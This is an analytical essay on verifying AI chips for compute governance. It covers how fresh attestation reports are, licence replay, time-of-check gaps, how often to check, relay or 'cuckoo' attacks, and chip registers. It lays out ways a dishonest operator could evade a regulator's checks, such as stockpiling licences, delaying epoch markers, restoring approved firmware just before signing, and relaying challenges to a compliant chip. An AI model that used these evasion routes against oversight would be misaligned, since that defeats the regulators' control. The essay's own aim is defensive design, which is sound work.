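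Some reports will be in transit when the marker changes. A chip signs the 10:00 marker at 10:59:59, and its report arrives at 11:00:01, when the 11:00 marker is current. If reports are spread evenly and take two seconds to arrive, five or six will be in transit at each change, or about 130 a day. A regulator that accepted only the current marker would reject these genuine reports. A chip can also receive the new marker before the verifier does and sign a value that the verifier does not yet recognize.

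Birkholz and colleagues list several remedies in RFC 9334. The verifier can ask the chip to try again, hold a report until the missing marker arrives, or keep a window of recent markers and accept any of them. The window needs more markers if messages are slow or intervals are short. If a marker's trip to the chip and the report's trip back take at most D in total, and the interval between markers is T, a window of ⌈D/T⌉ + 1 markers is enough, where ⌈D/T⌉ is D/T rounded up. With hourly markers, a total delay of five minutes requires two markers and a delay of six hours requires seven.

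A longer window lets older reports pass. If the regulator accepts the previous marker throughout the next hour, a report can be up to two hours old. If it knows that messages never take more than five minutes, it can accept the 10:00 marker only until 11:05, which limits the age to 65 minutes.

An attacker on the network can try to alter, replay, drop, delay or reorder markers. An operator gains nothing by delaying markers on the way to its own chips, because their reports will look older than they are. It would gain by delaying markers on the way to the verifier, because reports with the 10:00 marker continue to pass until the 11:00 marker arrives. Signed markers and sequence numbers let the verifier detect forgery and reordering, but Birkholz and colleagues concede that these cannot stop delay. A regulator can avoid the problem by generating the markers itself.

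The regulator has to check that the reports contain different device identifiers, as when several GPUs share a nonce. It needs a list of the expected identifiers and a record of which chips have reported in the current hour. At one bit per chip, the record takes 1.25 kilobytes.

For devices on very slow links, the draft suggests supplying a list of markers in advance, which the device uses one at a time. This suits a device whose owner is honest, but a dishonest operator can have a chip sign reports for the whole list at once and then release them on schedule, as with the hundred numbered reports from chip A.

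### Replaying a licence to the chip

Messages sent to a chip can also be replayed. Several proposals for governing AI chips would have a regulator issue signed licences, without which a chip slows down or stops. This approach is usually called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that unlocks a set amount of computation and then expires. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), chips check in periodically for extensions, and the licences can arrive over a network or on physical media. In these schemes the chip is the verifier, and the operator who delivers the licence has an incentive to reuse it.

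Petrie's 2024 design changes the chip's firmware. The regulator signs each licence, a small file containing a device identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the identifier is its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used. It records the number before adding the allowance. Otherwise, the operator could cut the power after the chip added the allowance but before it recorded the number, and then use the licence again.

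The record of used licences needs the same protection as any other counter. If it is in flash memory, the operator can copy the memory, use licence 42, restore the copy and use licence 42 again, so a one-week licence can be reused indefinitely. Petrie proposes keeping this record in eFuses, but these have few bits, which limits how many licences a chip can use. A hundred bits over a five-year life allow one licence every 18 days. If the regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, some chips could keep running for 18 days. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses another licence and another bit.

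Numbering licences in increasing order does not prevent an operator from stockpiling them. The operator can save licences 43 to 60, for example, and keep its chips running long after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators ask for a signed report showing that a chip has used its earlier ones. This report must also be fresh.

The chip can instead send a nonce to the regulator. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each controlling an essential operation. A block generates a random 128-bit nonce, the operator passes it to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence for that nonce alone. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so the operator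 has no permanent record to roll back.

For a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence at about 10⁻²⁵. Those figures multiply to 3.65 trillion licences, a tenth of the number Petrie uses, which makes the chance about 10⁻²⁶. Either is negligible if the nonces are random. But the nonce generator is on a chip in the operator's building, whereas a regulator's generator would be out of the operator's reach. An operator that could force the generator to repeat nonces could reuse old licences. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness in each block, and having some blocks form a nonce from a fixed identifier and an antifuse counter. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses per block. Writing to them requires a high voltage from outside the block,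 which an attacker might be able to cut off, so a block should confirm that the write succeeded before it adds any allowance.

A nonce requires a message out and a message back after every restart. Numbered licences can be issued in advance and carried into an isolated site on a disk, which is convenient for honest operators but also lets licences be stockpiled.

Putting an expiry date on the licence would not avoid these difficulties, because the chip would need a clock and the operator would now want it to run slow. Signed time messages give less protection in this case, because the operator can withhold them and the chip will continue to accept an expired licence. Epoch markers have the same weakness, since a chip that never receives a new one remains in the old interval. An allowance that runs out with use avoids this weakness, because it keeps falling even if the operator withholds messages.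 Petrie's 2025 paper compares this arrangement to a deadman's switch, and argues for it on the ground that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location.

An operator can withhold a policy update, such as a new list of banned firmware, in the same way. A protected version number stops the operator from restoring an old policy once the chip has received a newer one, but it does not help if the chip never receives the update. A regulator could address this by including the current policy in every licence, so that the chip cannot continue to run without it.

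### The four methods compared

The table compares the methods for dating a chip's report, assuming that the attestation key is secure. None of them prevents the operator from relaying the request to another chip.

| Method | Messages | What the verifier stores | What it has to trust | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | One challenge and one report per check | Each nonce until it is answered or expires | Its own random number generator | Load the approved firmware for the check and remove it afterwards |
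| Timestamp | One report per check | Nothing for each chip | The chip's clock and whoever can set it | Set the clock ahead and sign reports for future dates |
| Counter | One report per check | The highest number accepted from each chip | The chip's protected memory | Stockpile reports and release them in order |
| Epoch marker | One broadcast per interval and one report per chip | Recent markers and a list of chips that have reported | The sender of the markers and its link to the verifier | Collect a report early in the interval and send it at the end |

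## A fresh report about a state that has changed

A nonce, timestamp or epoch marker shows how recently a report was signed. The facts in the report may be much older than the signature, and they may stop being true as soon as the chip has signed. An operator can exploit either weakness without replaying an old report.

### From the measurement to the decision

Birkholz and colleagues list the events that occur between a measurement and the decision based on it. The table applies their list to chip B. In this example, one office of the regulator appraises B's report, and another relies on the verdict to issue a weekly licence for the chip.

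| Event | Time | Age of the signature | Age of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| B starts and measures its firmware | Monday 08:00:00 | – | 0 |
| The verifier sends a nonce | Thursday 14:00:00 | – | 78 hours |
| B signs the report | Thursday 14:00:02 | 0 | 78 hours |
| The verifier appraises the report | Thursday 14:00:05 | 3 seconds | 78 hours |
| The licensing office issues the licence | Thursday 16:00:00 | 2 hours | 80 hours |
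| The verdict expires | Friday 14:00:05 | 24 hours | 102 hours |

The verifier knows from the nonce that the signature was at most five seconds old when it appraised the report. To date the measurement, it also needs the chip to report the interval between measuring and signing. Adding the two intervals gives 78 hours and 7 seconds, which is two seconds too high because the sum counts the time between the nonce and the signature twice. Birkholz and colleagues allow this calculation only if the verifier trusts the chip to report the interval correctly.

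If B can change its firmware only by restarting, Monday's hash is still correct on Thursday, provided B has not restarted. The two hours after the signature are more dangerous, because the operator can restart B with the old release at 14:01 and the licensing office will still issue a licence at 16:00 for a chip that no longer complies. A setting that can change while the chip runs could also have changed during the 78 hours before the signature.

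### What a GPU measures at startup

An NVIDIA GPU loads its firmware in stages. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100 derives its attestation key from both a secret in its fuses and measurements of some of this firmware. Different firmware would therefore produce a different key, which would need its own certificate. NVIDIA's checking software confirms that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

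The driver on the host loads other firmware onto the GPU later. Even the fuses, which the GPU also measures, can change during a chip's life. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that repairing a GPU by permanently switching off faulty memory channels changes its measurements. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 do not recognize the new values, so an honest operator's repaired GPU can fail the check.

NVIDIA calls the values in the report "runtime measurements", which distinguishes them from the reference values in NVIDIA's files. The term does not imply that the GPU scans whatever it is running. NVIDIA has not published which hashes, if any, the GPU recomputes on request and which it stored at startup, so a regulator should assume that each value dates from when the measured component last loaded.

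The CPU's report has a similar limit. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the report's contents as bootloader activity, hardware and firmware configuration, and other events logged at startup.

A setting can also differ from the state it controls. Gu and colleagues found that an operator can change the GPU's stored confidential-computing setting at any time, but the change takes effect only at the next reset. Until then, the stored value applies to the next session rather than the current one.

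Even hashes computed at the moment of signing would not show what job the GPU was running, because the report covers only its firmware and settings.

### The time of check and the time of use

Computer scientists call this kind of gap a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition and then acts on it, and an attacker changes the condition in between. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, define a version for small embedded devices as a game between a verifier and an adversary:

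1. The verifier picks a starting time t₀.
2. The adversary gets full control of the device's software and can request reports whenever it likes.
3. At a later time t₁, the verifier sends a challenge.
4. The adversary wins if the verifier accepts a report that the device's program memory contains M, although at some moment between t₀ and t₁ it contained something else.

An attestation scheme is secure in this sense if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning. An adversary can always win against ordinary challenge-response. If t₀ is Monday and the challenge comes on Wednesday, the adversary can run other code on Tuesday, restore M overnight and return an accurate report.

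A scheme that satisfies this definition shows how long the memory has been in the reported state, but it cannot stop the operator from changing the memory after the chip signs the report.

### How often to check

A regulator could try to catch temporary violations by checking often and at random times. Suppose checks arrive independently at an average rate λ, and a violation lasts for a time τ. Divide τ into n short slices. Each slice contains a check with probability of about λτ/n, so the chance that every slice is empty is about (1 − λτ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λτ) as the slices get shorter. The probability that at least one check falls inside the violation is therefore

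1 − e^(−λτ).

| Length of the violation | One check a day on average | One check an hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 4.1% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 99.97% |
| 1 day | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

To have a 95 percent chance of checking during a one-hour violation, the regulator needs about three checks an hour, or 72 a day. The operator gains nothing by splitting a long violation into short ones, since only the total time counts. With daily checks, the chance that at least one falls during thirty one-hour violations is 71 percent, the same as for a single thirty-hour violation.

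The checks must be unpredictable. If they come every day at noon, a 23-hour violation can fit between two of them. Choosing a random time within each calendar day is better, but an operator that has answered its check at 9:00 knows there won't be another until midnight. If checks come at random, independently of earlier ones, the expected wait for the next check is the same no matter how recently the last one came.

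Even a challenge that arrives during a violation may not detect it. The formula counts such challenges, but the report describes the chip's state when the chip signs. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malware can erase itself when it detects an incoming request, even if it does not know the schedule. An operator that carries the verifier's messages can likewise end the violation before the chip signs, by holding the challenge while it restarts the chip.

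Let R be the shortest time in which the operator can return the chip to compliance, and D the deadline for an answer. If R is three minutes and D is ten, the operator can save its job, load the approved firmware and sign the answer with several minutes to spare. Its chance of being caught is then zero, whatever the check rate λ. Frequent checks would still reduce the time it can spend in violation. If switching back also takes three minutes, hourly checks would reduce that time by about a tenth, which an operator might well accept.

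If D is shorter than R, the operator misses the deadline, and the regulator can treat this as a failed check. The exception is a challenge that arrives less than D before the violation ends, because the chip will be compliant by the deadline anyway. If τ includes the time it takes to return to compliance, the probability of catching the violation becomes 1 − e^(−λ(τ − D)). For a one-hour violation, hourly checks and a one-minute deadline, this is 62.6 percent instead of 63.2 percent.

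So the deadline matters more than the number of checks. It is hard to set because it must allow honest operators enough time for network delays and lost messages, yet be shorter than the fastest switch a determined operator could engineer. A timed challenge that occupies the whole chip would make the switch harder to fit in.

### Letting the chip keep the record

A chip that measures itself on a schedule gives the operator no incoming request to react to. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, propose this for embedded devices. At each scheduled time t, protected code in the device hashes the memory and stores the record

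(t, H(mem), MAC(K, t ‖ H(mem))),

where MAC is a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the secret key K can compute. A signature would also work. The records can sit in ordinary memory, since malware can delete them but cannot forge replacements, and a missing record is itself evidence of tampering.

The scheme separates the time between measurements from the time between collections, which are the same in challenge-response. If the device measures itself hourly and the verifier collects the records daily, the verifier gets 24 at a time, and the newest is half an hour old on average. Collecting more often reveals violations sooner, and measuring more often leaves less time for a violation between two measurements. Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular measurement intervals, derived from the secret key and hidden from other software, so that malware cannot time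 its activity to avoid the measurements. They also require a clock that software cannot change. Otherwise, malware could delete a bad record, turn the clock back and let the device make a good one for the same time.

On a simple microcontroller, the prototype needed 13 percent more registers and 14 percent more look-up tables (a basic unit of programmable logic) than the unmodified design, which is no more than comparable challenge-response attestation needs. The bigger drawback is that measuring 10 kilobytes takes about seven seconds on an 8 MHz device, which can do nothing else during that time. On a faster board, collection took only 0.015 milliseconds, compared with 286 milliseconds for a new measurement of 10 megabytes.

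An operator that owns the device can switch it off, and a chip that is off makes no records. If B's old release lacks the measuring code, B also makes no records while running that release, and the operator can claim that the chip was off for maintenance. To prevent this, the measuring code would have to be in read-only memory or in every release that the chip still accepts.

Self-measurement also leaves gaps, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate how much processor time it would take to close them. Measuring 4 kilobytes takes their microcontroller 3.6 million clock cycles. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to enter, do its work and leave, the device must spend less than a million cycles on useful work between measurements. This leaves under 22 percent of its time for that work.

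The alternative, RATA, is a small circuit that detects writes to program memory. In one version, the circuit copies the time from a secure clock at every write and stores it in a location that software cannot change. The next report covers that location, so the verifier can tell when the memory last changed. Malware that erases itself also updates the time, because the erasure is a write.

The other version needs no clock. After the memory changes, the circuit stores the nonce from the next authenticated request. Suppose the circuit holds the nonce r₁ after the check on 1 March. If the report of 2 March still contains r₁, the memory has not changed since that check. If the operator changes the memory, the next report contains a newer nonce, even if the operator has restored the original contents. The chip must verify that each request comes from the verifier, or the operator could hide a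 change by sending r₁ again afterward.

The version with a clock adds 1.4 percent to the microcontroller's registers and look-up tables. The version without one adds 4.8 percent to the registers and 3.8 percent to the look-up tables. Neither slows the device down. Reports can be faster, because a device whose memory hasn't changed can attest the 32-byte record instead of the whole memory.

RATA would suit a GPU's firmware better than its workload, because firmware seldom changes, while new programs load all the time and each would count as a change. A reset also counts as a change, so a legitimate restart would look like a modification. The record shows that something changed but not what. The design allows for an adversary who reprograms the device through a cable, but it assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware.

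### Attesting the job itself

Even a complete history of the firmware would not identify the job. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, write that GPU attestation has so far only checked code when it loads. They extend it to the path a program takes as it runs.

The verifier first maps the permitted paths through the CPU program and each GPU program it launches. During the run, monitoring software records the branches the programs take, and the verifier compares them with the map. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together, so one entry can cover a whole warp. This avoids recording a separate trace for each of a GPU's thousands of threads, which would produce an enormous amount of data. The system also checks which GPU program the CPU launches at each point and with how many threads. Without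 this check, an attacker could substitute one approved program for another, and each trace would look normal on its own.

The prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, and needs no special hardware. It detected an attack in which a buffer overflow diverts a GPU program. The paper describes the slowdown on standard benchmarks and eight AI workloads as moderate.

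WarpGuard is meant for an owner who wants to detect intruders. It trusts the operating system, the GPU drivers and the monitoring software. When a regulator is checking an operator, the operator controls all three and could submit a trace of some other run. The regulator would need the recording to happen in hardware or firmware that the operator cannot alter. Even then, a map of permitted paths covers only the code, and the same training code can process permitted or forbidden data.

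### Stored verdicts

After appraising a report, a verifier may issue its verdict as a signed token that the operator can present until it expires. Suppose a measurement is A old when the chip signs it, the verifier accepts answers up to W after sending the nonce, and the token is valid for L. When someone relies on the token, the chip's signature can be up to W + L old and the measurement up to A + W + L old. In the chip B example, the operator can restart with the old release at 14:01 on Thursday and still hold a valid token for almost 24 hours.

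Inspecting the token more often doesn't help. If the licensing office looks at a 24-hour token a hundred times, the regulator has still checked the chip only once. In the polling formula, λ is the rate of new reports.

A token also reflects the rules in force when the verifier issued it. If the regulator bans a firmware version at 15:00, a token issued at 14:00 to a chip running that version still shows a pass. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as part of freshness and say that a verdict should reflect the latest policy and reference values as well as the latest state of the device.

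They also let the relying party set its own limit on a token's age, which can be stricter than the expiry date. The relying party can send a nonce when the device presents the token, but a signed answer shows only that the presentation is new. To work out how old the facts are, the relying party also needs the device to report how long ago it produced the original evidence, and has to trust the device's timing.

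NVIDIA's list of results does not specify how long a verdict remains valid, so a regulator that uses these results should set its own limit. For 10,000 chips, one-day tokens require 10,000 appraisals a day, and one-hour tokens require 240,000. The licensing office could instead demand a new report immediately before issuing each licence. But a weekly licence is also a stored verdict, because it lets the chip run for seven days even if the reported state lasted only a few minutes.

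## The cuckoo attack: a compliant chip answers for another

A nonce or a clock shows that a report is recent but does not stop a relay attack, in which the operator passes the challenge meant for chip B to the compliant chip A and returns A's answer. Cryptographers studied the same problem in the 1980s while designing electronic identity cards.

### Mafia fraud

The cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had proposed an identity card that holds a secret number. A verifier sends the card random questions that only a holder of the number can answer, and the answers reveal nothing that helps anyone answer later ones. Shamir told a journalist that he could go to "a Mafia-owned store a million successive times" and the owners still could not impersonate him.

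In a 1987 conference paper, *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio described how a gang could impersonate a cardholder without learning her secret number. Alice pays for dinner at a restaurant the gang owns while a gang member buys a diamond in her name at a jeweller's. The jeweller's equipment sends a question to the gang member's fake card, which forwards it by radio to the restaurant's payment terminal, and the terminal passes it to Alice's real card. Her card's answer travels back the same way, and the jeweller concludes that Alice is in the shop. Desmedt and colleagues called this the mafia fraud.

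*Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) compares a relay attack to playing chess against two grandmasters. The player takes Black on one board and White on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the opposite board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so even a beginner will either win one of the games or draw both.

They also describe a version they call the terrorist fraud, in which Alice willingly helps someone else cross a border under her name by answering the customs officer's questions from a distance. This resembles the case of AI chips more closely, because a single operator owns both A and B and nobody has to trick A's owner. Having the card check who is asking doesn't help, since the conspirators can forward those messages too.

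As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the verifier put the card in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and query it there. They also want the card to keep the secret number hidden from its owner, who could otherwise give copies to other people.

### Parno's model

Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, found the same problem in computers that rely on a TPM, the security chip on the motherboard. A user, also named Alice, wants to know whether her PC is safe to use. She has a phone or USB device that she trusts to check the TPM's signature. The TPM's manufacturer has certified that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, but the certificate does not identify which computer contains that TPM.

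Malware on the PC can therefore forward Alice's challenge to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns. That machine runs approved software, and its TPM truthfully reports this. Alice decides her PC is safe and types her password, which the malware records. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

Parno then expressed the problem in formal logic. The model has seven predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a person, a computer or a TPM:

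- The user trusts a person.
- A computer is physically secure.
- A person says that a computer is physically secure.
- The user can trust a computer.
- The user can trust a TPM.
- A TPM is in a computer.
- A computer says that a TPM is in it.

Six axioms connect them:

1. If a trusted person says that a computer is physically secure, it is.
2. If a TPM is in a computer that is not physically secure, the user cannot trust the TPM.
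3. If a TPM is in a physically secure computer, the user can trust the TPM.
4. If a computer contains a trusted TPM, the user can trust the computer.
5. If a computer contains an untrusted TPM, the user cannot trust the computer.
6. If a computer says that a TPM is in it, the TPM is in it.

Axioms 2 and 3 reflect that TPMs resist software attacks but not determined hardware attacks. Axiom 4 relies on the TPM's reports, which let the user check the rest of the machine.

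In Parno's example, Alice trusts herself and says that her computer, C, is physically secure. The attacker has a machine, M, which is not physically secure and contains a TPM that we can call T. Malware causes C to say that T is in C. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. C is physically secure, because Alice says so and she trusts herself (Axiom 1).
2. T is in C, because C says so (Axiom 6).
3. Alice can trust T, because it is in a physically secure computer (Axiom 3).
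4. Alice can trust C, because it contains a trusted TPM (Axiom 4).
5. Alice cannot trust T, because T is in M, which is not physically secure (Axiom 2).
6. Alice cannot trust C, because it contains an untrusted TPM (Axiom 5).

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The error starts at line 2, which is false because T is in M. Under axiom 6, a computer's own statement determines which TPM it contains, even when the check is meant to find out whether that computer is lying.

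Alice would never notice the contradiction, because lines 5 and 6 depend on the existence of M, which she knows nothing about. From the facts she has, she can derive only the first four lines, which end with the conclusion that C is safe.

### Why a nonce does not help

None of the six axioms involves time, so proving that a report is new cannot repair them. The malware forwards Alice's nonce to M with the rest of the challenge, and T signs the nonce.

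*PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting the client software that connects to a protected application, treats replay and relay as separate threats. A compromised client carries the messages itself, so it can forward a request to a second machine that runs the expected software.

The chip that answers cannot prevent the attack either. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, point out that this remote chip follows the protocol correctly. It receives the same messages as in a legitimate check and has no information about which device it is in.

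Adding a device identifier to the signed message helps only if the verifier knows which identifier to expect. Sethi, Peltonen and Aura (2019) give a Bluetooth example in *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping*. A user wants to pair a phone with the device on the table, but that device is compromised and displays a six-digit code from a hidden device in the next room. The code matches the one on the phone, and the phone pairs with the hidden device. Including the hidden device's identifier in every message would not help, because the user chose the device by sight and has no identifier to compare. Sethi and colleagues trace the cuckoo attack to a similar gap, the lack of a secure link between a physical device and the long-term key of the security hardware inside it.

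### Why cutting the network is not enough

If the attack depends on a remote TPM, Alice could try disconnecting her PC. Parno considers having her turn off the network herself, or having her USB device plug the Ethernet port and jam the wireless signal. Alice could also time the response to rule out a distant TPM, although the TPMs of 2008 signed too slowly for that.

Even a perfect disconnection would not stop the attack, because the attacker has physical possession of T and can extract its private key. If the attacker gives the malware this key, T's certificate and a list of approved measurements, the malware can imitate T on Alice's PC without any connection. This follows from Parno's model, in which no axiom or predicate refers to a network. The malware only needs a source of answers that look like a TPM's, and either a stolen key or a remote chip can provide them.

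If nobody can copy a key, isolating the server prevents a remote chip from answering. But an AI server often contains eight GPUs, so when a verifier isolates the server to check the GPU in slot 2, the GPU in slot 1 can still answer in its place. The report then comes from the right server but the wrong GPU, through a relay that covers only a few centimeters.

Another approach is to remove the malware, so that C no longer gives false answers. Parno calls this circular, because Alice wants to contact the TPM to find out whether there is any malware. It makes even less sense for a regulator, since the operator installed the software that forwards the challenge.

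### Parno's two repairs

Parno keeps the first five axioms and replaces the sixth. One replacement relies on hardware: if a computer has a secure, hardwired channel between the user and a TPM, that TPM is in the computer. The other relies on cryptography: if a trusted person says that a TPM is in a computer, it is. In practice, this person has to give the user an authentic copy of the TPM's public key, or a hash of it.

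For the hardwired channel, Parno prefers a new port that connects directly to the TPM. It leaves almost no room for user error and involves no secrets, but manufacturers would have to agree on a standard and change their products. Existing ports are unsuitable because a USB device cannot communicate until the host computer addresses it, and a Firewire device can only read and write memory addresses, which malware can remap. A special button that starts a secure exchange would also work, but only if the user remembers to press it before connecting the verifying device.

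An ordinary cable guarantees that the challenge reaches the right machine, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues show that malware can divert it while drivers and other software carry it to the security chip. Having the chip answer only challenges that arrive through a particular port does not stop the attack, because the attacker can plug a second device into the same port on the remote machine and repeat the verifier's challenge there. The researchers' own solution needs a fingerprint sensor connected directly to the security hardware, which AI accelerators lack. It uses a person's fingerprint as the challenge because an attacker would find it hard to copy a finger in real time.

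The cryptographic repair needs a trustworthy source for the public key. A manufacturer could print a hash of the key on the computer's case, as a barcode or a string of characters. Parno regards the printed string as the best option that manufacturers might adopt, but the user has to type it in correctly. An attacker with access to the computer could cover a printed barcode with another one. The user could instead restart the machine and have its startup firmware display the key, but many motherboards did not protect this firmware from malicious updates.

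A trusted third party could also issue a certificate linking a TPM to a machine. Parno objects that it is unclear how the certificate would describe the machine in a way that lets the user recognize it. The third party would also have to use one of the other methods to find out which TPM is in which machine.

*SGXIO* (2017), a design for secure input and output on Intel processors, uses the cryptographic repair. A protected program uses the computer's TPM to check that the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, is intact. *SGXIO* gives the program the local TPM's attestation key in advance so that an attacker can't substitute a remote TPM. This works if whoever supplies the key has matched it to the right machine.

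### From Alice to a regulator

Parno's Alice can vouch that nobody has opened the case of her own computer, though she may not know what software is on it. A regulator has nobody at the server to vouch for the hardware except the operator it is checking.

Under Parno's original axioms, the regulator can't trust any chip. Nobody it trusts says that the servers are physically secure, so Axiom 3 never applies. If the regulator assumes that they are insecure, Axiom 2 implies that every chip is untrustworthy. To use signed reports, the regulator has to replace these two axioms with the stronger assumption that a chip with a valid certificate reports truthfully wherever it is, even if its owner is hostile.

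This assumption removes Parno's contradiction but not the attack. Suppose the operator claims that chip A is in the server that really contains chip B. A is genuine and reports truthfully, so the regulator can trust it. The regulator then concludes from Axiom 6 that A is in B's server, and from Axiom 4 that the server can be trusted. The statements are all consistent, but the conclusion is false. Better chips would make A's report more reliable, but it would still not be a report about B.

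Axiom 4 also needs to change, because a GPU's report, unlike a TPM's, does not cover the rest of the machine. Even if A is in the server, its report does not describe a second GPU beside it.

Both of Parno's repairs are harder for a regulator to use. A hardwired port requires someone at the server to plug in a device, and the operator could rewire the port to another chip beforehand. Alice could rule out such rewiring because she vouched for the hardware. The cryptographic repair requires a trusted person who knows which chip is in which machine. The manufacturer knows which key it put in each chip but may not know where the chip went after the sale.

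In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) have the data center's owner vouch for the machines. Their design is for users of a service on a rented confidential virtual machine who worry that the company running the service has secretly moved it to hardware in its own possession. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its servers, and the design links the virtual machine's report to one of those TPMs. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own hardware. That is reasonable when the provider has no stake in the service, but if the provider is the operator under investigation, it is vouching for itself.

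An inspector could instead check which key B holds. If the inspector asks B for a signed report through the server, the operator's software can forward the request to A, leaving the inspector in the same position as Alice with her phone. It would be safer to move B's board into a shielded test machine that the inspector brought. This applies the Faraday cage of Bengio and colleagues to an accelerator instead of an identity card. The test shows which key B holds, as long as nobody has copied another chip's key into the board, but it interrupts B's work and does not show where B goes after the inspector leaves.

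### Substitutes for a device, a place and a job

An operator can use a relay to support three kinds of lie. In a substitution of device, chip A answers for chip B. In a substitution of place, A answers for itself but is not where the operator declared it to be. In a substitution of work, A reports its own state while B does the computation the regulator wants to know about.

A cuckoo attack can affect commands as well as reports. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe a user who finds malware on a device and orders the device to reset, update or erase itself. An attacker can have another device carry out the order and send back the proof. Similarly, a regulator that orders a firmware update on B might receive a genuine confirmation from A, while B keeps the old firmware.

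Faking a chip's location matters most for export controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions that a company might install a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, and make it appear to be in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 kilometers away. The company could put a small computer at the Polish address to relay messages between the regulator and the chip. The chip would sign with its own key, and its report would be correct in every detail. The detour would delay the answer by about a millisecond, so the regulator would have to time the exchange very precisely to notice.

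An operator can also hide a move by substituting another device. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that an adversary could move the real chip and leave a decoy behind to answer the regulator's challenges. The decoy answers quickly because it is at the declared address. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) describe a controlled GPU that forwards its challenge to a compliant one elsewhere. They conclude that timing a network connection does not stop this unless the verifier can also identify the GPU that replied. IAPS likewise says that most proposals of this type combine a delay measurement with a cryptographic proof of identity.

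De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues illustrate the substitution of work with the analogy of a confidential meeting. The host asks each guest's phone for a signed log to prove that its microphone has been off. A dishonest guest records the meeting on one phone and submits the log of another, whose microphone was off the whole time. With AI chips, an operator might train a model on B and its neighbors, then present an authentic usage log from A, which did nothing forbidden, as the record of the training run.

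### Checking the answers against a register

A regulator can counter some of these lies by keeping a register that lists each chip under a unique identity. According to IAPS, the register might contain each chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the country or site where it is used. To help against a relay, the register must also contain the chip's public key, or an identifier that the manufacturer has certified together with that key.

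With this register, one registered chip cannot answer for another, because the regulator accepts an answer to B's challenge only from B's key. An operator therefore needs 10,000 chips to answer for 10,000 registered identities, provided that nobody has copied a key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem because it would let other chips pass as the registered one.

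Challenging every chip in the register does not reveal chips that are missing from it. If an operator has 10,500 chips and declares 10,000, the regulator can challenge all 10,000 and receive a valid report from each under its own identity. The other 500 are never challenged, so no other chip has to answer for them. The reports prove that the operator has at least 10,000 chips with approved firmware, but they cannot prove that it has no more than 10,000, because a chip that sends no report leaves no evidence in the reports of the others.

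IAPS compares location checks with the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. A phone sends an identification number when it joins a network, and the network refuses service if that number is on the register. AI chips are harder to block this way, because a stolen phone has to contact the network to be useful, whereas B can train a model without ever contacting a regulator. A chip that needed regular licences to run would be more like the phone.

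The regulator therefore shouldn't let operators compile the register. The manufacturer knows how many chips it has made and can enter each one before selling it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar system, in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers report every transfer. A later phase would add a documented chain of custody and random audits. If B has been in the register since it left the factory, the regulator will expect an attestation for B and have reason for suspicion if none arrives.

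The operator then has to explain why B does not respond. It could claim that B had failed or been sold to a company that no longer exists. If a regulator accepted such claims for 2 percent of the chips each year, an operator with 10,000 chips could remove 200 a year from supervision and keep using them. Requiring the operator to hand over failed chips would prevent false claims of failure.

Audits can find undeclared chips if the inspector can reach them. Suppose all 10,500 chips are in one hall and the inspector tests a random sample. Each test has a chance of about 4.8 percent of finding one of the 500 undeclared chips. After k tests, the chance of having found at least one is

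1 − (1 − 500/10,500)^k,

which reaches 95 percent at 62 tests. The inspector has to take the samples from the machines themselves, because a list from the operator would leave out the chips in question. If the undeclared chips are in another building, the chance is zero.

A register helps only indirectly against substitution of place. It only records where someone claimed the chip is, and A's signature is equally valid from Gdansk and from Kaliningrad. But because the register specifies which key must answer, the operator can't leave a different chip at the registered site to answer in A's place. It has to forward the challenge to A, wherever A is, and the regulator can then try to detect the extra distance by timing the answer.

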